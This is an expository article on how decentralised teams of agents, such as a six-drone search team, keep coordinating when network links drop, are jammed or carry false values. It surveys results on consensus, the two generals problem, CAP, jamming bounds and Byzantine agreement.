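# Decentralised multi-agent decision-making when network links fail or are attacked

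## Coordinating without a centre, and what can go wrong in the network

Decentralised multi-agent decision-making is the problem of getting several machines or programs to act as a team when none of them directs the others. Each member senses part of its surroundings, exchanges messages with the teammates it can reach, and picks its own next move. Drone fleets, warehouse robots, sensor networks and vehicle convoys can work this way, and so, more recently, can groups of language models that split a task. All these teams need a network, which can lose messages, delay them or carry false ones, sometimes because someone is attacking it.

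### Six drones and a hillside

Suppose six drones, A to F, have to search a hillside for a missing walker, with no ground controller to divide the area among them. Each drone is an agent, meaning a robot, program or language model that observes, communicates and chooses its own actions. Its local observation is what its camera picks up from the ground below. A message is anything it radios to a teammate, such as "cell 40 clear" or its next heading. The communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others, with agents as points and links as lines. A, B and C search the western half within range of one another, and D, E and F do the same in the east. The only link between the two groups is between C and D, so information from A reaches F only if C and D pass it on.

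Each drone uses its own observations and the messages it receives to keep a search map that marks every cell as clear, unsearched or worth a second look. Shared belief is the general term for what agents believe about the world after pooling observations and messages in this way. Each of the six drones has its own copy of the map, and nothing forces the copies to match. The joint action is the set of six moves that the drones make at one moment. A heading that would otherwise suit drone A wastes battery if drone B takes it too.

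Karakasis and Saad (2026) simulated a team very like this one in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, and their scoring rule fairly describes what coordination means for this team. The score rises for each cell a drone sees that no drone had seen before, and falls when two drones cover the same new ground or fly too close together. In *Beyond Robustness*, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) treat area coverage similarly, with extra robots speeding up the work at most in proportion to their number, and only while they avoid repeating each other's work.

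### Why there is no controller

Gielis, Shankar and Prorok (2022) point out in *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* that the best assignment of robots to tasks comes from an algorithm that collects every robot's costs in one place. Warehouse and delivery systems often run that way.

The main argument against a central controller is that every agent depends on it. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) describes a central controller as a single point of failure that is also exposed to delay, congestion and attack. If the ground station goes down, all six drones lose their instructions at once. Gielis and colleagues put the access time of a 4G network at around 50 milliseconds, but a drone in a tight formation may need a position update every 10 milliseconds. Range is also a problem. A mobile network needs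 masts, their antennas usually serve people on the ground, and a remote hillside may have no coverage.

Without a controller, each drone decides on partial information. Searching makes this worse, because drones must spread out to search efficiently, and spreading out weakens their links. *COSMO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for robots that build maps together, includes an analysis of one set of robot communication records. Robots that were far apart were unlikely to connect, but distance had no visible effect on bandwidth once they did. This thin evidence suggests that distance tends to cut links between robots rather than gradually slow them.

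A team can also work without messages. The drones could split the hillside into six strips before take-off and never transmit again, but if one crashed, no other drone would take over its strip. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, rates swarms that don't communicate as immune to jamming but less efficient at coordinating.

### The decision problem in plain words

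Researchers usually model the drones' situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The state at each step includes where the drones are, how much battery each has left, and what lies in each cell. No drone sees the whole state. Each gets its own observation and picks an action using only what it has seen and done so far. The six actions and chance together determine the next state, and the team earns a single shared reward. A solution gives each of the six drones a rule for choosing its next action from its own history. The team may work out the rules together before take-off, but each drone applies its own in the air.

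Splitting the view this way makes planning far harder. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents. No polynomial-time method can solve it, and an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a single agent with a partial view. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, have about 10^23,517,968 sets of rules to choose from over ten steps. In practice, people settle for good rules instead of the best ones, often using multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and error to maximise a reward.

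The kind of problem a team faces depends on how well its members can communicate. Amato notes that if messages were instant, free and noiseless, the drones should share every observation at every step, which would make the problem centralised again. Real teams fall somewhere between that and no communication at all. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, divide the cases in between into costly, delayed, lossy and intermittent communication. They object that existing models of these cases treat the channel as something the agents cannot influence, when a drone that drops into a gully for a closer look may lose its link by doing so. In their own model, the time until an agent can next share information depends on the state of the world and on what the agents do, so the drone has to weigh the closer look against the risk of losing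 contact.

### From a lost message to a lying teammate

A network stressor is a sudden event that degrades the network or the conditions the agents act in. The common failures below are ordered roughly from mild to severe, though a long partition can harm a search more than a short spell of jamming.

Random loss removes isolated messages. If D numbers its messages, C sees at most a gap in the numbering, and the next report normally makes up for the lost one.

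Message delays are hard to handle. Wi-Fi makes a best effort at delivery but, as Gielis and colleagues stress, sets no upper limit on how long a message may take, and it delivers a smaller share of messages as more robots join. Until a late message arrives, C cannot tell it from a lost one. By then its contents may be out of date, and without a time stamp C could overwrite newer information with them.

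Losses also come in bursts. D banks behind a ridge and ten reports in a row disappear, including the repeats that would have covered for a single loss. C observes a run of silence and then normal service. Karakasis and Saad model the physics with one ratio, and a message gets through only when the ratio reaches a threshold:

signal quality = P / (σ² + I) × |h|² × d^(−α) × L × ξ

P is the sender's power, σ² the background noise, I the interference from other transmitters, h the fading from scattered signals, d the distance, α the rate at which the signal weakens with distance, and L the losses in the atmosphere. The last term, ξ, is 1 in normal service and 0 when the link abruptly fails. Unrelated problems such as too much distance, a noisy channel or a broken radio can therefore each push the same number below the threshold, and in every case C receives nothing.

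A partition is a split of the communication graph into groups that cannot reach each other. If the C–D link drops, A, B and C are cut off from D, E and F. Only C and D see the link fail. To A and B, everything nearby looks normal, except that they stop receiving updates from D, E and F. Each group can keep building a map that is internally consistent but no longer matches the other group's.

When an agent crashes or runs out of battery, its neighbours permanently stop hearing from it and nobody searches its share of the hillside. The effect on the network depends heavily on which drone is lost. Without A, the other five can still reach one another. Without D, the team also loses its bridge, which cuts E and F off from the others. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) uses this point to distinguish faults from attacks. In a large network, a random fault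 rarely hits the one node that keeps it connected, whereas an attacker who knows the graph will target that node. Among the six drones, a random crash hits C or D one time in three, but an informed attacker hits one of them every time.

Jamming, the deliberate blocking of a channel so that messages do not arrive, is cheap. Pirayesh and Zeng (2021), in *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks*, describe a 10-dollar USB device that one can easily program to disrupt the Wi-Fi of a home or office. A jammer that transmits constantly drowns out incoming messages and also stops Wi-Fi devices from sending, because they wait for a quiet channel first. This gives the receiver some evidence, which *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) lists as unusual signal strength, a channel that stays busy too long, and a high rate of packet errors. A jammer that transmits only while others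 are transmitting generally leaves less evidence. According to *Efficiency and detectability of random reactive jamming in carrier sense wireless networks* (2018), a receiver cannot always tell such an attack from an accidental collision between two senders that cannot hear each other.

Tampering means changing a message between its sender and its receiver. A message still arrives, so the receiver can't detect tampering by noticing that one is missing. For example, D sends "cell 40 unsearched" but C receives "cell 40 clear", which looks like any other message. C can detect the change only if the message carries a cryptographic check or contradicts something C has learned another way.

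If D itself lies, its false messages also pass the cryptographic check, because they really do come from D. In the literature on consensus (the state in which all correctly working agents hold the same value or decision), a misbehaving agent is called malicious if it sends the same false value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, which includes telling different neighbours different things. Pirani and colleagues observe that an attacker can send each neighbour something different over point-to-point links, but not over a wireless broadcast. Suppose D tells C that cell 40 is clear and tells E that it is unsearched. C and E would have to compare these reports to notice the conflict, and the only route between them runs through D.

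### What silence tells a neighbour

Most of these failures look the same to C, which stops receiving messages from D. D may have crashed, a jammer may be drowning out its signal, or a ridge may be blocking it. D may also be flying normally with nothing to report.

Researchers in distributed computing have known about this ambiguity for decades. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) assumed no limit on message delay and no synchronised clocks, conditions under which one process cannot tell whether another has died or is running very slowly. The usual workaround is a failure detector, a component that marks a neighbour as "suspect" if it does not reply in time. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) treats that output as a hint, which can be wrong and still be useful. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) requires more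 than a single timeout before marking a process as suspect, since the process may be working correctly but slowly.

Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, worked out what a receiver can infer from silence when messages do have a known time limit. Say the drones agree that D will call within a minute if it sees the walker. If neither D nor its link can fail, a silent minute means that D has seen nobody. If D can fail, silence means only that D has seen nobody or that something has broken. But if at most f agents can fail and f + 1 agents watching the same thing are all silent, the receiver can be certain that there was nothing to report, because at least one of them must be working. So if at most one drone can crash, two drones watching the same gully are enough.

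This result allows for agents crashing but assumes that the links are reliable. If one jammer covers the eastern half, it silences both D and E, and C can then conclude nothing from the counting argument. Regular "still here" messages are a more modest remedy. They use some battery and airtime, and if they stop arriving, C can rule out "nothing to report" as the reason for the silence, but no other explanation.

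### Reliability, robustness, resilience

Engineers often blur three terms for how well a team copes. Reliability, in Alshammari and Bennis's account, is the probability of meeting a performance target, such as 99 in 100 of D's messages reaching C within a tenth of a second. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designer has foreseen and bounded. Prorok and colleagues add that a robust system does this without changing its structure. For example, a search plan is robust to losing one message in five if it still covers the hillside without being changed. Resilience is the ability to recover from shocks that nobody modelled, usually by reorganising. The drones would be resilient if, after D crashed, E and F redivided the eastern half and C flew out to regain contact with them.

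The meaning of "resilience" is not settled. In much of the control literature, including the survey by Pirani and colleagues, a resilient algorithm is one that tolerates specified kinds of attack, which sounds closer to robustness by Prorok's definition. Alshammari and Bennis try to make resilience measurable using recovery time, which is how long a team takes to regain correct beliefs or good actions after a stressor, and durability time, which is how long it then keeps them.

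Their measures treat beliefs and actions separately because a count of the cells searched cannot show which of the two failed. If tampering has put "cell 40 clear" on B's map, B skips the cell. This is a failure of belief, since B flies correctly given its map. If A and B hold the same correct map and both head for the nearest unsearched cell, the failure is one of action, and they need a rule for who goes where rather than more information about the hillside.

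### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about such teams comes from proofs, simulations, experiments with language models and field experience. A proof, such as a theorem about averaging under jamming of limited duration or about W-MSR (a rule by which each agent discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging), holds for any network that fits its assumptions, but it cannot establish that the radios in a particular deployment fit them. Simulation lets researchers replay the same stressor hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, but the results are only as good as the radio model. Selden, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found in *BotNet* that typical multi-robot simulators often use simple radio models, and that a more accurate model limited even flocking and formation control in teams of 10 to 2,500. Experiments with language-model agents show how actual agents react to a missing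 or false message. They need a comparison run on an undamaged network, because these teams often fail even when the network works. Amato cites an analysis of 1,642 runs across seven frameworks with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Field experience reveals events that nobody thought to model. *ACHORD* (2022), on robots with intermittent links, describes one robot that got stuck out of radio range and another that acted as a relay and recovered its data. A single episode shows that such a rescue is possible, but not how often to expect one.

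## What is proved about links that drop or are jammed

### Two generals and the last message

One kind of coordination is impossible when links can lose messages, even if every agent is honest and runs a correct program. In the standard example, two generals are camped on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

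Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no finite number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack, even if every messenger gets through. Suppose some plan worked after k + 1 delivered messages. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other would also have to attack without that message, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating this step removes every message, and the second general would then have to join an attack without ever having heard of it.

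Acknowledgements don't help, because each one becomes the new last message. Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The generals can be certain of attacking together only if the attack is common knowledge, and each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. It follows that neither general ever attacks under any correct protocol, which *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem.

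Drones C and D would face this problem if they had to lift a rescue sling together and one lifting alone would tip it over. They don't face it while searching, because a mistimed move then only wastes battery. Halpern and Moses also show that agents can often achieve weaker goals, such as both acting eventually or within a fixed time of each other, when they can't achieve exact simultaneity.

### Accepting a small risk

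If agreement cannot be guaranteed, the best remaining goal is a small probability of disagreement. The lowest achievable probability depends on whether the losses are random or chosen by an opponent.

In the hostile case, an opponent decides which messages to destroy in each of R rounds. In a method Varghese and Lynch published in 1996, one agent picks a secret number k at random between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. Every agent also tracks its "information level". It reaches level 1 once it has heard from everyone, directly or through others, level 2 once it knows that everyone else has reached level 1, and so on. At the end, an agent acts only if it has received k, knows that all the others were willing to act, and has a level of at least k. Two agents' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if k equals the higher level. Because the opponent can't see k,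 the chance that they disagree is at most 1/R.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) proves that no method can bring the chance of disagreement below 1/R in R rounds. The earlier lower limit was 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap. The proof builds a chain of runs from one in which every message is lost, where an agent must refuse to act, to one in which every message arrives, where it must act. At each of the R steps along the chain, the agent's probability of acting can rise by no more than the permitted chance of disagreement. Because that probability must rise from 0 to 1, the permitted chance must be at least 1/R. Bringing the risk down to 1 in 1,000 against a clever jammer therefore takes 1,000 rounds.

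Agreement is far easier to reach when messages are lost at random. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir, with Pierre Fraigniaud and Sergio Rajsbaum, 2026) studies broadcasts that reach everybody with probability p and nobody with probability q = 1 − p, where the sender never learns which happened. Agreement still can't be guaranteed. But the same three researchers had shown in 2025 that two agents can reduce the chance of disagreement to the smaller of q and p² + q², raised to the power of the number of rounds, and that this is the best possible. If 90% of broadcasts succeed, the chance of disagreement after three rounds is 1 in 1,000. Each round starts from the previous round's decisions, and once the agents agree, they stay in agreement.

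The two tasks differ slightly. In the random-loss version, two agents who both start with "yes" must end with "yes" even if they hear nothing, whereas a general who hears nothing must stay put. But most of the difference between 3 rounds and 1,000 comes from the opponent.

With three agents, the best rule for a single round depends on p, the probability that a broadcast succeeds, and q, the probability that it is lost. If more than two thirds of broadcasts succeed, each agent should choose 1 if any value it knows is 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule fails with probability q. On a worse channel, each agent should choose the majority of the values it knows or, in a tie, the opposite of its own value. This fails with probability 2p²q + q³, which is 37.5% when half the broadcasts are lost, compared with 50% for the first rule. For longer exchanges, Patt-Shamir and co-authors give a two-round method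 that needs at most one broadcast per agent and fails with probability qⁿ for n agents. Six drones losing one broadcast in ten would disagree about once in a million attempts. These results assume that each broadcast reaches either all the other agents or none of them. That assumption describes a faulty transmitter well, but it doesn't hold if a ridge blocks the link between C and D but not the one between C and E.

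### Acting or waiting during a partition

A partition makes the choice starker, because no number of retries gets through. Suppose the team keeps a single record of which drone will inspect cell 40, and the C–D link fails. A or B may then claim the cell, but F receives nothing either way, so it can't tell whose name the record should hold. It can answer anyway and risk being wrong, or wait until the link returns. Gilbert and Lynch sketch the same proof for web servers in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. It establishes the best-known result on the subject, that during a partition a team can't guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that every answer matches a single up-to-date record. They add that slow messages cause the same problem. If F must eventually answer and message delays have no limit, it may give a wrong answer even when no messages are lost.

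Keeping the record consistent can therefore mean delaying operations until the partition heals, as *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) describes. A common compromise lets a group keep making decisions only if it contains a majority of the agents, since two separate groups can't both have a majority. Gilbert and Lynch give a matching limit for crashes. On a network that only eventually delivers messages promptly, consensus is possible only if fewer than half of the agents crash. A majority rule works badly for the six drones, because losing the C–D link splits them three and three and neither side can make decisions. With a seventh drone, one side would have a majority and could continue.

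Gilbert and Lynch also note that designers often divide a system into parts and make a different choice for each. On the hillside, both halves of the team can keep searching and merge their maps later, since the worst outcome is searching a cell twice. But if the team carries only one medical kit, the decision on where to drop it should probably wait until the halves reconnect.

### Averaging with neighbours

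Many quantities that a team shares need no single moment of decision. The drones might each have an estimate of the wind speed and want to settle on the average. The usual method has every agent repeatedly replace its number with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours':

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the number agent i holds at step t, and w_ij is the weight it gives to agent j. The weights used by each agent add up to 1, and w_ij is zero if i can't hear j. A popular choice, the Metropolis weights, needs only local information. If agent i has d_i neighbours, it gives neighbour j the weight

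w_ij = 1 / (1 + max(d_i, d_j))

and keeps the remainder for itself. Both ends of a link calculate the same weight, so whatever one agent gains in an exchange the other loses. The total never changes, which is why the team ends up at the true average of its starting values. The two generals are no obstacle, because the agents only get closer and closer and none of them ever has to know that the others have finished.

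Suppose four agents in a line hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12. With all three links working, every weight between neighbours is 1/3, and after 19 steps all four agents are within 0.1 of the average, 6. If the middle link is cut before they start, each agent has only one neighbour and the weights become 1/2. The two pairs settle at 2 and 10 in one step and stay there until the link returns. Meanwhile, each pair agrees and appears to have finished, judging by its own values. In the first step after the link returns, the two middle agents move to about 4.7 and 7.3. The outer agents follow, and all four are within 0.1 of 6 after 18 steps with the link restored. The partition delays them but leaves no permanent error, because 2, 2, 10 and 10 have the same total as the original values.

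The agents can converge to the average even if the graph is never connected at any single moment. Suppose the two outer links work only on odd steps and the middle link only on even ones. The four numbers then go from 0, 4, 8, 12 to 2, 2, 10, 10, then 2, 6, 6, 10, then 4, 4, 8, 8, and the spread keeps halving every two steps. All four agents are within 0.1 of the average after 13 steps. This is faster than with all the links up, because Metropolis weights make an agent with more neighbours take smaller steps towards each one.

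Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) proved that agents averaging over two-way links reach consensus if time divides into successive intervals of bounded length and, in each interval, the links that worked at some point would together connect the whole team. This condition is called joint connectivity. Moreau (2005) extended the result to one-way links, for which it is enough that in every interval some agent's information could reach all the others. Moreau also showed that with two-way links the intervals don't have to be bounded, though consensus may then take arbitrarily long.

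The theorem assumes joint connectivity but doesn't ensure it. A search plan that sends the eastern drones over the ridge for good violates this assumption, however well the drones average. Whoever plans the flight has to make sure that contact recurs, for instance by having C and D meet every ten minutes.

When links fail at random, the team reaches consensus with probability 1 if each link works at each step with some fixed probability above zero, independently of the past, and the links that can work connect everyone. In any stretch of steps, there is some chance that every link works at least once, so such stretches keep occurring in an endless run. Each one shrinks the disagreement by at least a fixed factor, and no step in between widens the range of values.

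How fast the team converges depends mainly on the shape of the graph. Each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement by the weight matrix's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute size. For the line of four, this is about 0.80, so roughly 20% of the remaining disagreement disappears per step. If all four could hear one another, every weight would be 1/4 and they would reach the average in a single step. In a line of 100 agents, only about 0.03% disappears per step, and halving the remaining disagreement takes some 2,100 steps. Random link loss slows convergence further. If each link in the line of four works half the time, and an agent adds the weight of a missing neighbour to its own, the gap between the expected values and 6 shrinks by about 10% per step instead of 20%.

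Those speeds assume that losses are independent. A ridge that blocks a link for five minutes violates that assumption, but joint connectivity still guarantees consensus if the link keeps coming back.

### When only one side hears

The results so far about the average assume that a link fails in both directions at once, but radio links often fail in only one. Suppose two agents hold 0 and 4, and each moves halfway towards any value it receives. The message from the first arrives, so the second moves to 2. The reply is lost, so the first stays at 0. Their average was 2 and is now 1. If the link then works perfectly, both settle at 1. Moreau's theorem still holds, because they have reached consensus, but they agree on 1 instead of the original average of 2, and neither can tell that anything went wrong.

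Letting an agent move only if its partner moves too does not fix this, because the two would have to guarantee joint action over a lossy link, which is the two generals' problem again.

Push-sum methods avoid this problem by not using paired moves. Each agent holds two numbers, a sum that starts at its own value and a count that starts at 1. At each step it divides both into equal shares, keeps one share and sends one to each agent it transmits to. It estimates the average by dividing its sum by its count. If the sums build up in one part of the network, the counts build up there in the same proportion, so the ratio still gives the correct average when links work in only one direction.

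Plain push-sum fails if a link drops a share. Running sums fix this by having an agent send the total of all the shares it has ever sent over that link, instead of only the latest share. The receiver subtracts the last total it received from the new one and adds the difference to what it holds, so the next message that gets through also delivers everything lost before it.

The same two agents show how this works. The first holds a sum of 0 and a count of 1, the second a sum of 4 and a count of 1. Each sends half, and the second agent's message is lost:

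| | First agent: sum, count | Estimate | Second agent: sum, count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0 | 4, 1 | 4 |
| After step 1 (message to first agent lost) | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| After step 2 (both arrive) | 3, 1.25 | 2.4 | 1, 0.75 | 1.33 |
| After step 3 (both arrive) | 2, 1 | 2 | 2, 1 | 2 |

In step 2 the second agent sends a running total of 3 and 1, the sum of the lost share (2 and 0.5) and the new one (1 and 0.5). The first agent receives this total, which restores the true average without any sender having to detect the loss.

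The method requires each agent to know how many others it is transmitting to, and every link it uses must eventually work again. If the second agent had crashed after step 1, the lost share would never have been recovered. A receiver also has to trust the totals, so an agent that reports false ones can shift the average by any amount.

### How much jamming a team can survive

A jammer chooses when to block a link, so theorems about random loss don't apply to it. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) studies a single machine steered over a network by a remote controller. While the link is jammed, the machine keeps applying the last command it received. The paper makes no assumption about the jammer's strategy except that the total time jammed up to time t is at most κ + t/τ, where 1/τ is the maximum long-run share of time jammed and κ allows for a long burst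 at the start.

The machine stays stable if the share of time it is jammed is small enough. With very frequent updates, the theorem's limit on that share approaches λ / (λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which errors die away under control and ρ is a cautious estimate of how fast they grow without it. The machine then tolerates jamming for up to half the time if ρ equals λ, and up to a quarter of the time if ρ is three times λ.

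When messages are sent at separate moments, limiting only how long a jammer is active isn't enough, because it can block every message with tiny bursts timed to each transmission. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) follows a later model, by De Persis and Tesi (2015), that also limits how often attacks start.

Senejohnny, Tesi and De Persis (2016), in *A Jamming-resilient Algorithm for Self-triggered Network Coordination*, carried both limits over to a team without a controller, in which the jammer can attack each link separately. Over any period of length T, they assume for each link:

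- number of jamming bursts ≤ η + T/τ_f
- total jammed time ≤ κ + T/τ_d

So τ_f is roughly the average time between the starts of bursts, 1/τ_d is the share of time jammed, and η and κ allow for short-term excesses. If Δ is the time between retries, the link survives when

1/τ_d + Δ/τ_f < 1

The second term accounts for the time after each burst, when the agents may wait up to one more retry interval before trying again. Suppose C and D retry every 0.1 seconds, the jammer blocks them 60% of the time, and a new burst starts every half-second on average. The left-hand side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the link survives. With κ at one second and η at 1, the theorem guarantees a successful transmission within 6 seconds of any failed attempt. If the jammer spreads the same 60% over bursts that start every 0.2 seconds, the sum is 1.1 and the guarantee no longer holds. Retrying every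 0.05 seconds would restore it.

The condition is close to necessary, because once the limits allow the sum to reach 1, they also allow some pattern of jamming that blocks the link forever. A team can tolerate losing a link completely if the remaining links still connect everyone. Drones A, B and C can do without any one of the three links among them, but the whole team depends on C–D. If a fraction β of attempts also fails for reasons other than jamming, the sum plus β has to stay below 1.

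The retry scheme is called self-triggered because each pair of neighbours schedules its next contact using the values compared at the last one, with no common clock. If their values differ by at least a chosen tolerance ε, each starts moving towards the other at a fixed speed. Otherwise, neither moves in response to the other. They then wait for a time proportional to the gap between them, set so that at least half the gap remains at the next contact and they can't overshoot. Agents that are far apart therefore communicate rarely. If the link is jammed, they stop moving towards each other and retry at the shortest permitted interval, Δ = ε / (2(d_i + d_j)), until they get through.

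Under these conditions, all n agents come to rest within ε(n − 1) of one another in a finite time, which is a loose bound for a large team. Senejohnny and colleagues simulated 40 agents with four neighbours each and ε = 0.005. The six links they list were jammed 45% to 59% of the time, and the links' attack rates satisfied the condition. The starting values lay between 0 and 1, but the theorem guarantees only that the final values are within 0.195 of each other. A smaller ε tightens the bound but requires faster retries. Even at 0.005, the shortest retry interval is about 0.3 milliseconds, far below the access time of a 4G network. Slower-moving agents would allow a longer interval, since it depends on how quickly the gap between agents can close.

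The proof also requires agents to detect jamming. Senejohnny and colleagues suggest listening for a busy channel or waiting for an acknowledgement. However, their model assumes that a link is up or down for both neighbours together, which is false when an acknowledgement is lost. One agent would then start moving while the other, treating the exchange as failed, stayed still, as in the example with 0 and 4.

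### Jammers with limited energy

These bounds take the jammer's behaviour as given. But a jammer with limited energy has to decide when attacking will do the most damage, and defenders can respond. *Consensus and Clustering of Dynamic Resilient Multiagent Systems under Repeated Games* (Nugraha, 2022) models this as a repeated game played while the agents average their values. The attacker moves first, choosing which links to cut and for how long. The defender then chooses which of them to restore, which could mean transmitting with more power to overcome the interference. Both players have limited energy and know the graph and the agents' current values.

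Nugraha solves the game backwards, first finding the defender's best reply to each possible attack and then the attack that does best against those replies. In some versions the two sides care about how well connected the graph is. In others they also care about how far apart the agents' values are, which gives the attacker a reason to split the team into clusters that settle on different numbers. From the solution he derives an upper limit on the time to consensus, which depends on the network and the two sides' resources. In a setting with a more powerful attacker, the agents may never reach consensus. In later chapters both players plan several steps ahead and revise their plans as they go, and the player with better planning parameters, such as a longer horizon, does better.

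The result leaves a gap for teams without a controller, because it assumes a single defender who sees the whole network and decides which links to restore. Six drones on a hillside would have to agree on that decision among themselves, using the links under attack. It seems fairest to read the game as showing what a well-informed defence could achieve.

### Attacks on the weights

An attacker can also leave the messages unchanged but alter how much weight each agent gives them. For example, two agents might each move a fraction w of the way towards the other's value at each step. If w = 0.5, they agree after one step. If w = 1, they swap values forever, and if w = 1.2, the gap between them grows by 40% at each step. If w is negative, each agent moves away from the other.

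Fabris and Zelazo (2023), in *A Robustness Analysis to Structured Channel Tampering over Secure-by-design Consensus Networks*, calculated how far an attacker can change the link weights before agreement fails. A network manager sends the agents coded weights before they start and then takes no further part, and the attacker corrupts the codes. The agents adjust continuously, so overshooting isn't a problem, but a weight that falls too low is. If the attacker targets one link, consensus survives any change smaller than 1/r, where r is the effective resistance between the link's two ends. Pirani and colleagues define effective resistance by treating the graph as an electrical circuit in which a link of weight w is a resistor with resistance 1/w.

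If every weight among the drones is 1, the C–D link has a resistance of 1, because no other route connects its ends. The drones can still reach agreement if the attacker reduces this link's weight, as long as it stays above zero. A and B are also connected through C, which lowers the resistance of the A–B link to 2/3 and raises the permitted change to 1.5. A negative weight on that link makes A and B push each other apart, but the pull through C still brings them together as long as the weight stays above −0.5.

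Fabris and Zelazo proved similar guarantees for attacks on several links at once and for agents that update in steps, where the guarantee also depends on the step size. The limit for several links is generally conservative, so a team may still reach agreement after changes that exceed it. This extra conservatism disappears on a graph without loops. Designers can also make it harder to break the agreement by choosing a code in which a large error changes the weight only slightly, because the attacker then has to corrupt the code more heavily.

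## What is proved about participants that send false values

Averaging does not protect against an agent that misreports its own value. If drone D always reports a wind speed of 30 and ignores what the others send, the other five drones' estimates move towards 30 and settle there. Pirani and colleagues show that one such stubborn agent is enough to cause this. Retries and running totals don't help, because every message arrives as D sent it.

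### Three agents and one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies one agent giving an order to others. Suppose A tells B and C either to land or to keep searching, and B and C then compare what they heard. In a correct method, all honest receivers follow the same order, and if A is honest, they follow the order A gave.

Suppose A is honest and orders B and C to land, but C lies and tells B that A said to search. B has to land, because an honest A ordered it to. Now suppose A is the liar. It orders B to land and C to search, and C truthfully tells B that A said to search. B has received the same messages as before, so it lands again. By the same argument C keeps searching, so two honest drones have followed different orders.

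*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty one, contrary to what engineers had generally assumed. Lamport and co-authors warn against trusting informal arguments like the sketch above, because equally plausible ones in this field have turned out wrong. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gave a short rigorous proof. Suppose a correct program exists for three agents that each start with 0 or 1. Take two copies of each agent and join them in a ring, A B C A B C, where the first three start with 0 and the last three with 1. Each neighbouring pair in the ring receives messages that it could also receive in a real team of three whose third member lies. So the first B and C must choose 0, and the second A and B must choose 1. But the first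 C and the second A are also neighbours, so they must agree, which contradicts those choices.

The limit for larger teams follows from the limit for three agents. If six agents could tolerate two liars, three agents could each simulate two of the six and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. In general, a team needs N ≥ 3B + 1 agents to tolerate B Byzantine ones. Lamport and colleagues prove that approximate agreement, such as getting honest agents to act within ten minutes of each other, requires just as many agents.

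Four agents can tolerate one liar. One agent, A, sends an order to the other three, each of them tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of its three values. If A lied, the other three still end up with the same three values and so choose the same order. If one of the receivers lied, each honest receiver still has two true copies of the order and only one false one. Tolerating more liars requires extra rounds in which agents also pass on the relayed messages, so the number of messages grows quickly. One order takes 9 messages with four agents and one liar, 156 with seven agents and two liars, and 3,609 with ten agents and three liars.

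Digital signatures remove the limit for orders of this kind. C can no longer invent an order from A, and if A signs two different orders, B and C can compare them and see that A lied. Lamport and colleagues prove that honest agents can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. Both methods assume that every message arrives, which isn't guaranteed when drones are jammed.

### Routes and rounds

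Having 3B + 1 agents is enough only if all agents can reach one another directly. When they depend on relays, the number of separate routes matters too. Suppose D's value reaches A by two routes and the copies differ. One relay must have lied, but A can't tell which. A third route through different relays lets A take the majority value. Since B liars can corrupt B routes, A needs 2B + 1 routes that share no relay. The graph's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it, must therefore be greater than 2B.

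The team of six drones is large enough to tolerate one that sends false values, but its connectivity is only 1, because losing C or D would split the team. If D sends false values about what E and F have seen, the western drones have no other source to check them against. Pirani and colleagues note that sufficient team size and sufficient connectivity are both necessary when agents are Byzantine. For malicious agents, which send the same values to all their neighbours, sufficient connectivity alone allows reliable exchange of information.

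Any method that reaches exact agreement despite B faulty agents also needs at least B + 1 rounds of messages in some runs. This is true even if the faulty agents can only crash (Decentralized Thoughts, a research blog, 2019). In lecture notes on distributed systems, Aspnes explains that when messages are signed, a faulty agent can hold back a value until the last round and then reveal it to only some of the others, who have no time left to pass it on. An extra round would fix this, unless a second faulty agent does the same in that round.

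Agents that make random choices can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, though rare runs still take the worst-case B + 1. *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Early Stopping, Optimal Resilience and Polynomial Complexity* (2015) describes an earlier protocol by Garay and Moses that takes at most f + 5 rounds if only f agents actually misbehave. With that protocol, a team prepared for 20 liars would finish in at most 5 rounds instead of 21 when everyone is honest.

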